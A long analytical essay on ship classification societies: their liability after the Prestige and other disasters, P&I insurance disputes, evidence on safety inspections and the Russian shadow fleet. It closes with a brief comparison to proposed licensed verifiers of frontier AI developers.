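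The Fund replies that a society is an independent contractor that surveys a ship for its owner and takes no part in sailing it. On this view, the convention doesn't apply, and French law allows ten years, a deadline the Fund met with two weeks to spare. The Fund's member states broadly agreed at their spring 2025 meeting, according to Comité Maritime International's report *The IOPCFunds*. IOPC Funds' *Record of Decisions of the November 2025 Sessions* (2025) shows that France and the Fund had both appealed by November 2025.

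The Fund's own claim is now for only about €14.4 million. IOPC Funds' *Siniestros que afectan a los FIDAC* (2025), a Spanish-language note on the case, explains that the Fund had to give up its claim for money it had paid in Spain, because Spain had already lost in New York. The Bordeaux court asked both sides to address only whether the claims could proceed, so it has not yet considered whether ABS surveyed the ship badly.

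### Sharing the flag state's immunity

A state is generally immune from suit in another country's courts over acts of government. Classification societies have claimed the same immunity because they issue safety certificates for flag states. ABS claimed it in France, arguing that its work on the Prestige was tied to the sovereignty of the Bahamas, the ship's flag state.

In April 2019 the Court of Cassation rejected this. It treated classification and statutory certification as separate activities, and held that only certification on a state's behalf could qualify for immunity. The legal distinction is clear but hard to apply on board, where a single hull survey often serves both purposes.

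The European Court of Justice took a different approach in May 2020, in case C-641/18. The Al Salam Boccaccio '98, a Panamanian ferry, sank in the Red Sea in 2006, killing more than 1,000 people. Relatives and survivors sued RINA in Genoa, where it has its head office, and RINA claimed immunity because it had classed and certified the ferry for Panama.

The court held that a society acting for a state is immune only if it used public powers, meaning powers beyond those that private parties normally have. RINA had worked for a fee under a private contract with the shipowner and checked the ferry against standards that others had set. If it withdrew a certificate, the law, not RINA, required the ship to stop trading. The court left the Genoa judges to confirm these points, but its reasoning makes immunity hard to claim in the European Union, even for statutory certificates. The families still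 had to prove that RINA was at fault.

European law also makes societies liable to the flag states that authorise them. Under Directive 2009/15/EC, a member state that has to pay damages for an accident can recover from the society the share that the society caused. The amount is uncapped if the society acted wilfully or with gross negligence. For other negligent or reckless conduct, the state may agree to a cap of at least €4 million for death or injury and €2 million for property damage.

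These minimums are tiny compared with the damage from a large spill. In the Erika's case, €2 million is 0.4% of the damage. The right also belongs to the state, so it helps victims only if they can first make the state pay.

### A billion dollars of cover

The Prestige's owner had insured its liability for oil pollution with the London P&I Club for up to $1 billion. The club deposited the €22.8 million that the convention required. Victims can claim up to this amount directly from the insurer even if the owner broke the terms of the policy, but not if the owner's wilful misconduct caused the damage.

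Above that amount, the club relied on its policy, which had a "pay to be paid" clause that made the club liable only after the owner had paid the full claim out of its own money. Clubs are meant to reimburse members for what they have spent. But an owner whose main asset has sunk probably can't pay hundreds of millions of euros first, and if it can't, the club owes nothing more. The policy also required disputes to go to arbitration in London.

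Spain and France claimed against the club in the Spanish criminal courts, under a Spanish law that lets victims sue an insurer directly. The courts ignored the clause and held the club liable up to the $1 billion limit, according to the CML CMI Database, a collection of maritime cases. The club meanwhile went to arbitration in London, and the Spanish and London decisions have conflicted ever since.

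| Date | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| February and July 2013 | London arbitrator | Spain and France must arbitrate; the club owes nothing until the owner has paid |
| March 2019 | Spanish court | Claimants may enforce about €855 million against the club |
| June 2022 | European Court of Justice | The arbitration cannot block recognition of the Spanish judgment |
| Early 2023 | Two London arbitrators | Spain and France must compensate the club for suing in court |
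| December 2024 | English Court of Appeal | England will not enforce the Spanish judgment, but the club gets no compensation |
| May 2025 | UK Supreme Court | Spain cannot appeal again on enforcement |
| October 2026 | UK Supreme Court | The club gets its compensation awards back |

The London decisions rest on the principle that anyone who claims the benefit of a contract must accept its conditions. Spain wanted money under the insurance policy, so it had to accept both the arbitration clause and the pay-to-be-paid clause. The European judges were more concerned with victims' rights and the recognition of judgments between member states. Insurance Journal's *Top EU Court Says Insurer Must Pay Spanish Claim* (2022) reported their ruling as a victory for Spain.

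That victory did not help Spain in England. The Court of Appeal accepted that the European ruling was binding on the point it decided, according to a summary of the judgment, *Kingdom of Spain v. The London Steam-Ship Owners' Mutual Insurance Association Limited* (2024). But it refused to recognise the Spanish judgment on another ground, that doing so would contradict the arbitrator's award and so breach English public policy.

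The latest ruling came on 28 October 2026. *Full Steam Ahead* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the UK Supreme Court decided unanimously that Spain and France had broken a contractual duty to arbitrate and owed ordinary damages. They must cover the club's past defence costs. If anyone enforces the Spanish judgment against the club, Spain and France must also pay the club an equal sum.

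Spain could still pursue the club's assets in another European country, but it would then owe the club, in London, whatever amount it collected. The club might struggle to recover that debt, because states have some immunity from enforcement. After 24 years, the club will most likely pay nothing beyond its original deposit.

### What the victims received

The Spanish Supreme Court set the damages for the Prestige in December 2018, with corrections in early 2019. The sums in the IOPC Funds' note can be used to compare those damages with what the victims have received.

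| | € million |
|---|---|
| Awarded for pollution damage | 885.0 |
| Awarded for purely environmental and moral damage | 554.1 |
| **Total award, before interest** | **1,439.1** |
| Paid by the 1992 Fund | 147.9 |
| Deposited by the club | 22.8 |
| Damages paid by ABS | 0 |
| **Total paid** | **170.7** |

The payments come to about 12% of the award. The Fund does not cover purely environmental or moral damage, and the payments come to 19% of the pollution damage alone. Both percentages are slightly too high because some of the money went to claimants outside the Spanish case.

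Many fishermen and businesses did better than this. They could claim from Spain's economy ministry instead of the Fund, according to Consorseguros' *Environmental liability the sinking of the vessel Prestige*, an article in a Spanish insurance journal. In those cases Spanish taxpayers bore the loss. The conventions provide quick and fairly certain payment after most spills, but after the worst ones they leave most of the cost with the polluted country.

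### Should certifiers be liable?

Liability would give a society a financial reason to be accurate. In the earlier invented example, a society did better by passing a corroded tanker and keeping its client unless the ship's breakup would cost it more than $30 million. RINA's €35.8 million exceeded that. But ABS has paid no damages, and a society that thought the two outcomes equally likely would expect to pay about €18 million, which would not by itself justify losing the client.

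There is also an argument from fairness. The owner may be a company with one ship and no other assets. ITIC says outsiders increasingly sue societies partly because such companies are hard to sue, and partly because societies have wealth and insurance. From a society's point of view, it is paying for someone else's neglect just because it has money. But the society examined the steel and the victims could not, so there is a reason to sue it besides its money.

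The main argument against liability is that full damages could ruin even a careful society. Suppose such a society faces a one in 20,000 chance each year that a given tanker breaks up and a court blames the survey. If the damage is $500 million, the expected cost is $25,000 a year, which the society could pay out of the $60,000 it earns from the ship. But one such accident would consume a year's earnings from more than 8,000 tankers. Only a very large society could carry that risk alone. Smaller ones would have to insure it, pool it or leave the market. If some left, owners would have less choice and regulators would find it harder to dismiss a bad society.

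Insurance would reduce a classification society's losses from a wrong certificate, but it would also weaken the society's incentive to survey carefully, unless insurers charged careless societies more. Insurers may be able to match premiums to care better than hull underwriters do for ships, since a society has thousands of surveys to sample. It is unclear whether they do so in practice.

There is little evidence that liability makes surveyors defensive. Lord Steyn's concern was a prediction, and RINA still classes ships after paying compensation for the Erika oil spill. Insurers such as ITIC are willing to cover societies at today's level of risk. None of this shows what would happen if societies regularly faced claims of hundreds of millions.

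A compromise is to hold societies liable only for recklessness, as the French courts did with RINA. This protects a society from ruin over an honest mistake, but it can discourage thorough inspections. Recklessness under the convention requires knowledge that damage is likely, and a surveyor who never enters a ballast tank knows less about it than one who does. Liability for ordinary negligence up to a fixed cap, which the European directive uses between societies and flag states, avoids this problem. A cap of perhaps $50 million would be enough to change the society's decision in the example above and would be far easier to insure than the full cost of a spill, though it would leave most of that cost with someone else.

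## Did certification and inspection make shipping safer?

Ships sink much less often than they did a generation ago, and large oil spills have become rare. Most of the decline in spills came before the reforms that followed the Erika spill. Several other things changed in the same decades, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from certification.

### Fewer spills and fewer lost ships

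ITOPF's *Oil Tanker Spill Statistics 2025* (2026) covers accidental spills from tankers since 1970 and excludes those caused by acts of war. ITOPF, a non-profit that advises on spill response, counts spills of more than 700 tonnes as large and those of 7 to 700 tonnes as medium.

| Period | Large spills a year | Medium spills a year | Oil lost in the period (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 24.5 | 54.3 | 3,195,000 |
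| 1980s | 9.4 | 36.0 | 1,175,000 |
| 1990s | 7.7 | 28.1 | 1,134,000 |
| 2000s | 3.2 | 14.9 | 196,000 |
| 2010s | 1.8 | 4.5 | 164,000 |
| 2020–2025 | 2.3 | 4.8 | 42,000 |

Seaborne oil trade grew for most of this period, so the risk per tonne carried fell even faster. The slight rise in the 2020s could easily be chance. At the previous decade's rate, we would expect about 11 large spills in six years, and there were 14. The amount of oil lost depends heavily on single accidents. The Prestige spill alone accounts for about a third of the oil lost in the 2000s.

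Large spills averaged 10.2 a year from 1990 to 1994, 5.2 from 1995 to 1999 and 3.8 from 2000 to 2004. The Erika broke up in December 1999, so the reforms that followed cannot explain the halving in the 1990s. They may have contributed to the later, smaller fall of about a quarter.

Total losses of ships of all kinds have also fallen. Allianz Commercial, a large marine insurer, reported more than 200 a year in the 1990s in *Maritime Trends to Watch 2025* (2025). In its next annual review, Allianz Commercial (2026) counted 555 losses from 2016 to 2020 and 350 from 2021 to 2025, a fall from 111 a year to 70. The world fleet grew over that decade, according to The Maritime Executive's *2025 Claims Data Shows That Shipping Has Come a Long Way* (2026).

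The two reviews seem to count losses differently. The earlier one gives 681 for the ten years to 2024, while the later one, Allianz Commercial's *$125 billion in vessel and cargo value awaits passage*, gives more than 900 for the ten years to 2025. So the earlier review's 27 losses for 2024 and the later review's 43 for 2025 do not show that losses rose. The insurer credits an increased focus on safety measures, which could include almost anything that owners, classification societies or governments did.

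### What else changed

Several changes overlapped with the fall in tanker spills:

- International rules required most large tankers ordered from July 1993 to have double hulls, so that a grounding could tear the outer hull without releasing the cargo.
- After the Erika and the Prestige, governments brought forward the dates by which single-hulled tankers had to leave service, and many old ships went for scrap.
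- Satellite positioning spread in the 1990s, and by the end of 2004 most large ships had to carry transponders that broadcast their identity and position.
- Oil companies began to share reports of their own tanker inspections in 1993. They use this "vetting" to decide which ships to hire.
- Tanker operators have needed a certified safety-management system since 1998.
- IACS members introduced the closer hull surveys of the Enhanced Survey Programme in 1993.

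Hull surveys can explain at most roughly a third of the fall in large spills. Of the 480 large spills that ITOPF records since 1970, groundings caused 150, collisions 144, hull failures 60 and fires or explosions 54. Another 14 have no known cause. Large spills fell from 245 in the 1970s to 18 in the 2010s, a drop of 227. Even if all 60 hull failures and all 14 unexplained spills had happened in the 1970s, about two-thirds of that drop would still have come from reductions in other kinds of accident.

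This limit gives the societies slightly too little credit. Their surveyors also check steering and engines, whose failure can put a ship on the rocks, and their engineers wrote many of the rules for building double hulls. Still, the share of medium and large spills caused by groundings fell from 30% in the 1970s to 8% since 2010, as we would expect from better navigation and double hulls.

Hull failures also caused a much smaller share of spills after the 1990s. Better surveys could explain this, but so could the scrapping of old tankers.

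### How the societies compare

Port inspection records offer a more direct comparison. The table of recognised organisations in Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts only detentions with at least one defect that inspectors attribute to the classification society. In 2025 these averaged 0.43% of inspections, compared with 4.18% for detentions from all causes.

The table covers three years and starts from a yardstick of 2%. A society can have more or fewer detentions than this by luck, so the Memorandum calculates two limits from its number of inspections, *N*:

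*limits = 0.02 × N ± (0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.02 × 0.98))*

The Dromon Bureau of Shipping, a society outside IACS, had 640 inspections. The yardstick for that number is 12.8 detentions, with limits of about 6 and 19. Dromon had 7 detentions, so its performance was rated medium. It would have been rated high with 6 detentions and low with 20.

The Memorandum then moves the yardstick up or down one percentage point at a time and repeats the calculation to produce a score called the excess factor, where lower is better. For example, the societies grouped as "Other" had 35 detentions in 342 inspections. This would be too many with a yardstick of 7% but not with one of 8%, and their score is 6.72.

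| Society, 2023–2025 | Inspections | Detentions | Rate | Excess factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | 6,270 | 5 | 0.08% | −1.89 |
| DNV | 18,350 | 26 | 0.14% | −1.84 |
| RINA | 6,878 | 25 | 0.36% | −1.54 |
| ClassNK | 8,908 | 42 | 0.47% | −1.42 |
| Indian Register of Shipping | 259 | 4 | 1.5% | 0.36 |
| **All twelve IACS members** | **69,352** | **172** | **0.25%** | |
| Dromon Bureau of Shipping | 640 | 7 | 1.1% | 0.04 |
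| Bulgarian Register of Shipping | 273 | 11 | 4.0% | 1.35 |
| "Other" | 342 | 35 | 10.2% | 6.72 |
| **All societies outside IACS** | **4,832** | **130** | **2.7%** | |

Inspectors blamed societies outside IACS for a ship's detention about eleven times as often as they blamed IACS members. Nine IACS members rank as high performers and three as medium. But a society can keep a good record after leaving IACS. IACS withdrew the Russian register's membership in 2022, and the register had no such detentions in 146 inspections.

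Some of the gap is due to differences in ship type. In 2025 inspectors detained 6.8% of the general cargo ships they inspected and 2.7% of the oil tankers, counting detentions for any reason. The ships classed by societies outside IACS are smaller on average, and probably include more old coasters.

Inspectors also differ in how they treat deficiencies. *The Global View on Port State Control* (Knapp and Franses, 2006) compared the probability of detention across several inspection regimes and concluded that the differences mainly reflected the port states and their inspectors' treatment of deficiencies, and not necessarily a ship's age, flag, class or owner. The Paris table avoids the largest of these differences because all its inspections follow one set of procedures, but ships of different societies may still call at different ports and so meet different inspectors.

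Detention rates are also an unreliable guide to safety over time. The overall rate in the Paris region rose from 2.99% in 2019 to 4.18% in 2025, while total losses worldwide fell. Inspectors may have become stricter or better at finding bad ships, or maintenance may have worsened without yet causing many losses. The Paris MoU reports a "measurable decline in the quality of certain ROs" (recognised organisations). Its figures exclude ships that pass Europe without calling at a port, including some of the old tankers that carry sanctioned oil.

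### When good owners choose strict societies

Societies are hard to compare mainly because owners choose them. Suppose two societies, one stricter than the other, each class 1,000 ships, and their surveys have no effect. A careful owner's ship has a 1% chance of detention each year, and a careless owner's ship has a 6% chance. Most careful owners prefer the stricter society because its certificate helps them win charters.

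| | Strict society | Lenient society |
|---|---|---|
| Ships of careful owners | 900 | 300 |
| Ships of careless owners | 100 | 700 |
| Expected detentions | 9 + 6 = 15 | 3 + 42 = 45 |
| Detention rate | 1.5% | 4.5% |

The strict society's ships have a third of the lenient society's detention rate, although its surveyors have not improved a single ship.

Now suppose that the strict society's surveys do halve the risk on careless owners' ships. Its detentions fall from 15 to 12, and its detention rate falls to 1.2%. The surveys account for only 3 of the 33 detentions that now separate the two societies. An outsider who sees only the rates of 1.2% and 4.5% can't tell this case from one in which the surveys do nothing and the strict society has a few more careful owners.

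Class hopping can widen the gap. If surveys have no effect and 50 careless owners' ships move from the strict society to the lenient one, the strict society's rate falls to about 1.3% and the lenient society's rises to about 4.6%, but the total is still 60 detentions. Expelling the worst ships, as RINA did in 2000, also improves a society's record immediately, but shipping becomes safer only if the owners then repair or scrap those ships.

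An underwriter can use the gap whatever its cause. A certificate that careful owners tend to choose helps predict which ships will have accidents, even if the survey behind it changes nothing. But a government that wants fewer accidents needs to know whether the survey itself makes ships safer.

Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing ships of the same age, type and flag. The 2009 study of detentions in the Indian Ocean region accounted for several such factors. But owners' maintenance spending, which probably matters most, rarely appears in public databases.

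### What happens after a port inspection

The statistical evidence is better for port inspections, partly because researchers can follow the same ship from one inspection to the next. In *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections*, Cariou, Mejia and Wolff used 4,080 observations from the Swedish Maritime Administration for 1996 to 2001. They fitted Poisson models, which suit count data, and found that a ship's age, type and flag were significant predictors of its number of deficiencies. In 874 repeated inspections, they found 63% fewer deficiencies at the next inspection.

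This is a large effect, but inspectors may not have caused all of it. Owners would have repaired some of the defects anyway, and owners of the worst ships may have stayed away from Swedish ports after the first visit. A deficiency can also be something minor, such as an out-of-date document.

*Vessels at risk and the effectiveness of Port State Control inspections* (Mejia, Cariou and Wolff, 2010) examines how different types of deficiency changed between visits, using 42,000 Indian Ocean inspections. It credits port inspections with a major role in reducing accidents, but changes in deficiencies alone can't establish this.

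Knapp and Franses (2007), in *Econometric analysis on the effect of port state control inspections*, combined 183,819 inspections from several regimes with accident records from three sources over six years. They used binary logistic regression to estimate how each factor changes the odds that a ship has an accident. They could measure an effect of inspections on very serious casualties, such as the loss of a ship, but not on serious or less serious ones. Inspections may help most when a ship is in a dangerous state, or the records of smaller accidents may be too incomplete to reveal an effect.

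Inspectors deliberately choose risky ships, so inspected ships should have more accidents than others even if inspections help. This tends to hide any benefit of inspection, unlike owners' choice of classification society, which tends to exaggerate any benefit of classification.

Knapp and Franses (2008), in *Econometric analysis to differentiate effects of various ship safety inspections*, developed a method to separate the effects of detentions, deficiencies, the time between inspections and oil companies' vetting. This matters particularly for tankers, because an oil company may also have inspected a ship that has just passed a port inspection.

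### Dividing the credit

The evidence for improved safety is strongest for port inspection, which seems to have reduced both later deficiencies and the worst accidents. Classification probably prevented some hull failures, but fewer hull failures explain only a small part of the long decline in large spills. Classification may have improved safety more through the design of new ships than through surveys of old ones, though no study appears to have compared the two.

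The evidence that insurers made shipping safer is the weakest. Clubs and underwriters give owners a reason to keep their ships in class, and some clubs inspect ships themselves. But none of these studies measures whether ships became safer because an insurer required a certificate or sent a surveyor.

It may not be possible to assign fixed shares of the improvement to classification societies, insurers and port inspectors. Port inspectors check certificates that the societies issue, and their records expose weak societies. An owner might ignore a surveyor if no insurers or port inspectors took a ship's class into account. If each part depends on the others, removing any one could undo much of the improvement. Shares measured by what would be lost without each part would then add up to more than the total improvement.

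No study appears to have isolated the effect on safety of a particular society, or of moving from one to another. Cariou and Wolff's work on class hopping shows which ships tend to move, but not whether the move makes them less safe. To isolate a society's effect, researchers would need a change that affected its surveys but not which owners used it.

When the Indian, Croatian and Polish registers joined IACS in 2010 and 2011, they came under its quality scheme while keeping many of the same ships. Researchers could compare those ships, before and after the registers joined, with similar ships whose societies did not join.

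The fifteen-year rule on transfers offers another possible test, because it changes who checks overdue repairs. If the old society's check matters, ships that transfer at fifteen should have fewer structural defects afterwards than ships that transfer at fourteen. However, the comparison is fair only if owners do not time their transfers around the rule, and an owner with overdue repairs has a reason to transfer at fourteen.

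## What happens to ships that lose recognised certification and insurance?

A tanker without recognised class or club cover can keep trading as long as someone gives it cargo and a port accepts it. The shadow fleet consists of ships, mostly old tankers, that carry sanctioned cargo, often with doubtful flag, class or insurance. Iran and Venezuela have used such ships for years. The fleet grew rapidly after December 2022, when Western governments capped the price of Russian oil at $60 a barrel.

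### How large is the shadow fleet?

The size of the shadow fleet depends on how it is defined. The Atlantic Council's *The shadow fleet is undermining the maritime order more brazenly than ever* (2026) lists the fleet's usual features as sanctioned cargo, hidden ownership, old or neglected hulls, concealed movements and no insurance from an International Group club. It cites the shipbroker BRS, which counted 1,140 shadow oil tankers in August 2025, more than 18% of the world's oil tankers.

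In May 2025, the data company S&P Global counted 940 tankers that had broken sanctions, according to Western authorities, or were at high risk of doing so. Of these, 82% had no protection and indemnity cover, and 60% were at least 20 years old. A year earlier, it had counted 591 such tankers, 60% of them without cover. The number without cover therefore rose from about 355 to about 770, although the later count includes only tankers of at least 27,000 deadweight tonnes.

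It is harder to say how many of these tankers lack class with an IACS member. Even insurance is difficult to trace. Using public databases, the Kyiv School of Economics paper *Shadow Fleet Insurance* (2025) could identify the liability insurer of only 63.5% of the world's tankers.

### The Indian Register's removals

The Indian Register of Shipping, an IACS member, has removed 235 ships from class since 2023, according to Reuters' *India's ship certifier de-classed 235 vessels over sanctions since 2023* (June 2026). They were mainly oil tankers and totalled about 13 million gross tons. The average ship was about 55,000 gross tons, somewhat larger than the Prestige.

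The society's chairman, Arun Sharma, told Reuters that these ships were under sanctions and that the society had received no satisfactory explanation of why. He added that the society can refuse a ship with Russian or Iranian owners, but can't stop a ship it has already accepted from carrying Iranian oil the next day.

In *Safety Oversight Must Not be Pushed Out of Sight*, Sharma (2026) argues that classification societies must comply with sanctions, but that a ship doesn't necessarily stop trading when it loses class with an established society. It may move to a less transparent flag or a weaker society, where the risk is harder to see. Sharma's society loses fees when it removes a ship, so he has an interest in this argument. But at least some ships do keep sailing. The tanker Davina was under sanctions, out of class and flying a false flag when American forces seized it in the Indian Ocean.

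Outsiders also lose information when a ship leaves class. If no society surveys the ship, a port inspector has no conditions of class to ask about.

### Substitutes for class, cover and flag

An owner whose ship loses class can get a certificate from a society outside IACS, such as the Russian Maritime Register of Shipping, which is no longer a member. The Russian register has a good record in European ports, so it is not necessarily lax, but that record is weak evidence about tankers that no longer call there.

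Russian insurers have replaced some of the clubs' cover. KSE's *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker* (2026) found that at least 44 tankers, 24% of the shadow tankers in its count, were insured by AlfaStrakhovanie, Sogaz or Balance Insurance. About a third of tankers in the Baltic have sanctioned Russian or Russia-linked insurers, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *Авария танкера Caroline Bezengi вошла в число крупнейших экологических инцидентов*.

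AlfaStrakhovanie is one of Russia's largest insurers, so it may well be able to pay a claim. But it is under European and British sanctions, so salvors and victims generally need a licence to accept its money.

Some other insurers exist, but they couldn't pay for a large spill. OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, warns in an advisory that ships in this trade may rely on insurers with too little capital or reinsurance to cover a major claim.

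Some cover is fake. TradeWinds, a shipping newspaper, reported that Ro Marine, a company registered in Norway, had provided insurance papers for more than 250 ships, and reported no evidence that the company had assets to meet a claim. The Maritime Executive's *Norway Uncovers Russian Scheme for Marine Insurance Fraud* (2025) reported that a routine check found the company had sent clients a forged letter of approval from Norway's financial regulator, with the wrong seal and a fake signature. Ro Marine gave its address as the Norwegian Shipowners' Association building, where it had never had an office. Investigators charged four people, and the regulator said the insurance was bogus, according to Reuters' *Firm Issued Fake Insurance for Russian Oil Tankers, Norway’s FSA Says* (2025).

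Owners can also fake a flag by claiming registration in a country that has not registered the ship. The IMO's database listed 587 ships with false flags in December 2026, according to The Maritime Executive's *Tanker Industry Highlights Conditions to “Rehabilitate” Shadow Fleet* (2026). False flags have become less common in Russia's shadow fleet, where the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, a research group, counted 101 in October 2025 and 45 at the end of June 2026.

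Many of these owners switched to the Russian flag. Babel's *Study*, a Ukrainian news report on the Centre's work, says that 107 ships joined Russia's register between January 2025 and June 2026, and 87% of them were already under sanctions. More than half had used a false flag between being sanctioned and joining. Only three ships joined in June. FleetLeaks' *Russia Absorbs Shadow Fleet Tankers at Record Pace* (2026), published in early October, reports that another 86 had joined since the start of July.

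### Who pays for the Caroline Bezengi?

On 8 June 2026 an explosion off Yemen disabled the Caroline Bezengi, a 25-year-old tanker carrying about 800,000 barrels of Russian crude to India. It drifted for three weeks and ran aground on an island off Oman on 30 June. Oil reached the Omani mainland in August. A specialist who studied satellite images for MarineLink's *Oil Spill From Sanctioned Tanker Reaches Oman Coastline* (2026) said the slick covered more than 2,000 square kilometres by then, but Omani officials gave a much lower figure.

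The parties that usually pay after a tanker spill were missing or declined.

| Possible payer | What it did |
|---|---|
| The registered owner, a Shanghai company | Did not respond to requests for help |
| The liability insurer, which claimed offices in Kyrgyzstan | Offered no known payment; the insurance papers appear to be fraudulent |
| Cameroon, the last known flag state | Removed the ship from its register in June |
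| IOPC Funds | Declined because it considered the incident an act of war |
| AlfaStrakhovanie, which reportedly insured the cargo | Reportedly agreed to fund the salvage |
| Oman | Coordinated the response and bore costs that nobody else covered |

AlfaStrakhovanie's role remains uncertain. In *A sanctioned Russian insurer has quietly emerged behind the salvage*, Sellers (2026) cites a Lloyd's List report that salvors needed a sanctions waiver before they could start work with the insurer's money. A month later, in *Shipping's two-tier system is now a structural risk, nations warn*, Rosanes (2026) still described Oman as bearing most of the cost.

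If AlfaStrakhovanie insured the cargo, it has a reason to pay for the salvage, because it could claim the proceeds from any oil the salvors recover. PortNews' *Maltese tanker Hydra nears grounded Caroline Bezengi off Oman* put the value of that oil at around $50 million. Salvors began pumping out the oil in November, according to PortNews' *British salvor Ambrey begins oil transfer from stranded Suezmax off Oman*. But a cargo insurer has no obvious duty to compensate Omani fishermen.

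Even a good club might not have compensated the fishermen, because the Civil Liability Convention has an exception for war and unconfirmed reports suggest that someone attached a mine to the hull. We also can't infer anything about the condition of the ship's steel from the explosion.

The lack of a reliable insurer probably mattered more while the ship was drifting. The Maritime Executive's *Monsoon Weather Abates, but the Caroline Bezengi is Still Leaking Crude* reports that salvors apparently offered to secure the ship before it ran aground, and suggests that sanctions and possible disputes over the cargo hindered them. A club could have hired a salvor within days, unless sanctions prevented it from dealing with the ship.

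The Arctic Metagaz, a Russian gas carrier, had this problem even though its flag was genuine. After an explosion in March 2026, it drifted in the Mediterranean for more than a month with almost 60,000 tonnes of liquefied gas on board. Babel reports that Russia did not mount a rescue and left Libya, Malta and Italy to deal with the ship.

### What coastal and port states can do

Port states can inspect, detain or turn away ships that call at their ports. The European Union also lists individual ships under its Russia sanctions. People and companies in the EU may not insure, finance or charter a listed ship, or give it access to a port (Morizur, 2026, *Can a US-Approved Sale Clean a Shadow Fleet Tanker?*).

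These powers are much less effective against a tanker that sails from Russia to India past several European coasts without stopping. The conventions on compulsory insurance rely mainly on flag states and ports to check certificates, so coastal states have started asking passing ships about their insurance.

Norway began a scheme of this kind on 11 August 2025, initially for six months. Its vessel traffic centre at Vardø contacts every foreign tanker that enters Norway's economic zone and asks for its certificate of insurance against oil pollution, according to the Norwegian Maritime Authority's *Measures against the shadow fleet*. The answers can help officials decide which ships to watch, but the scheme is voluntary. After the Ro Marine case, officials also have good reason to check that the insurer and the state certificate are genuine.

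Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, a warship may board a ship that it reasonably suspects of being stateless, including one flying a false flag. The Atlantic Council reports that the Baltic Sea countries, France, India and others inspected and detained more shadow ships in 2026 than in earlier years.

The crackdown on false flags has made some ships easier to identify but harder to stop, because Russia has responded with naval escorts and owners have joined its register. French commandos boarded the tanker Phoenix, also known as the Boracay, and France held it until October 2025. By January 2026 it was flying the Russian flag, according to The Maritime Executive's *Your Papers, Please* (2026). A warship can no longer board it on the ground that it is stateless.

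### The way back

On 2 December 2026 INTERTANKO, the trade association for independent tanker owners, set out what former shadow tankers must show before it will accept them. PortNews lists six conditions:

- transparent ownership
- credible management
- satisfactory technical condition
- an acceptable record in port inspections and oil companies' vetting
- class with an IACS member
- insurance with an International Group club

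INTERTANKO said that a new owner or removal from a sanctions list would not be enough. Its legal director also raised the issue of fairness to owners who had paid for compliance and good maintenance throughout. An earlier INTERTANKO rule already required new members to have IACS class, according to the South China Morning Post's *Tanker group tightens up membership*.

These are conditions for joining an association, and a tanker can trade without joining. But many charterers also want a ship to have IACS class and cover from a good club, so an owner who wants ordinary work will probably have to meet most of the conditions. That could be expensive for a ship that has gone years without a credible survey, because an IACS society would have few recent thickness measurements and might have to re-examine much of the hull.

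The US government wants to return some of these tankers to legitimate trade. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said in October that Washington was turning "dark tankers" into "legitimate" ones. Under the plan, investors would buy idle sanctioned tankers, repair them and use them to carry unsanctioned oil. Tankers are in such demand that a fifteen-year-old ship that carries about a million barrels is reportedly worth about four times its 2021 value. As of mid-November, the government had not published a rule or licence for the scheme.

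Morizur thinks that whether it works will depend on insurance. An EU listing attaches to the ship's permanent identification number, so it stays in force even if the ship is sold or the US lifts its sanctions. Ten of the International Group's twelve clubs operate from the UK, the EU or Norway, and can't insure a ship that remains on their governments' lists. The other two share large claims with those ten, so they would probably hesitate to insure it too.

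Owners can apply to European governments separately. In April 2026 the EU removed 11 tankers from its list, while adding 46 ships.

Few ships leave the fleet for the scrapyard. By August 2026, owners had sold 22 sanctioned tankers for recycling that year, according to PortNews' *Sanctioned tankers make up 58% of demolition deals* (2026). That is about 2% of the fleet that BRS counted. Sanctions also make scrapping harder, because shipbreakers in South Asia are unwilling to take these ships, according to S&P Global.

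### Excluded for sanctions, not for condition

The shadow fleet is strong evidence of displacement, because excluded ships have moved to other flags, insurers and certifiers instead of going out of service. But sanctions caused most of the exclusion and also created much of the demand for excluded ships. Russia needs tankers to export its oil, so it has a reason to offer them a flag and insurance.

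No government would have a similar reason to help the Piraeus company if its tanker lost class because of corroded frames. The company would need a charterer who didn't care about the missing certificate, and most large oil companies would refuse the ship. It is therefore probably harder to keep an ordinary substandard tanker trading than a shadow fleet tanker.

The condition of these ships is also poor evidence of how well safety surveys work. Many were old when they entered the trade, and some may already have had thin steel. Others may have deteriorated afterwards because their owners could no longer use good repair yards or saw no point in paying for them.

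The Indian Register's removals could help separate these explanations. Since it removed ships over sanctions, researchers could compare their later accidents with those of similar sanctioned tankers that kept recognised class for longer. Both groups would face sanctions, so a difference in accidents would be some evidence of how class affects safety. The comparison would need to account for attacks on ships and accidents that owners conceal.

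Counts of shadow tankers also leave out owners who turned down Russian oil to keep their IACS class and P&I club cover. Their ships are still in the ordinary fleet, and nobody knows how many of these owners there are.

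## Who should choose the certifiers of AI developers?

Shipowners choose and pay the societies that certify their ships, and most proposals for certifying AI developers would let developers do the same. The certifiers, called independent verification organisations (or "verifiers"), would be private bodies that a government licenses to audit or certify developers of the most capable general-purpose models ("frontier AI"). American legislators have begun to write rules for verifiers. Some critics would rather have insurers choose them.

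### The law so far

The most ambitious measure is the FRONTIER Act, which LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists as pending before a House committee. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

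The bill sorts developers by their size over the previous three years, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development, would have to retain a licensed verifier and give it access to unredacted records at any time. A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of such spending would need only a yearly audit of whether it follows its own published safety framework.

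The verifier would assess whether the developer's precautions are good enough for the expected benefits of its models to outweigh their catastrophic risk. A class surveyor can compare a plate's thickness with a number in the society's rules. No such number exists for the balance of benefit and risk, so two honest verifiers could disagree about the same developer. A developer could therefore find a lenient verifier more easily than a shipowner can find a lenient classification society.

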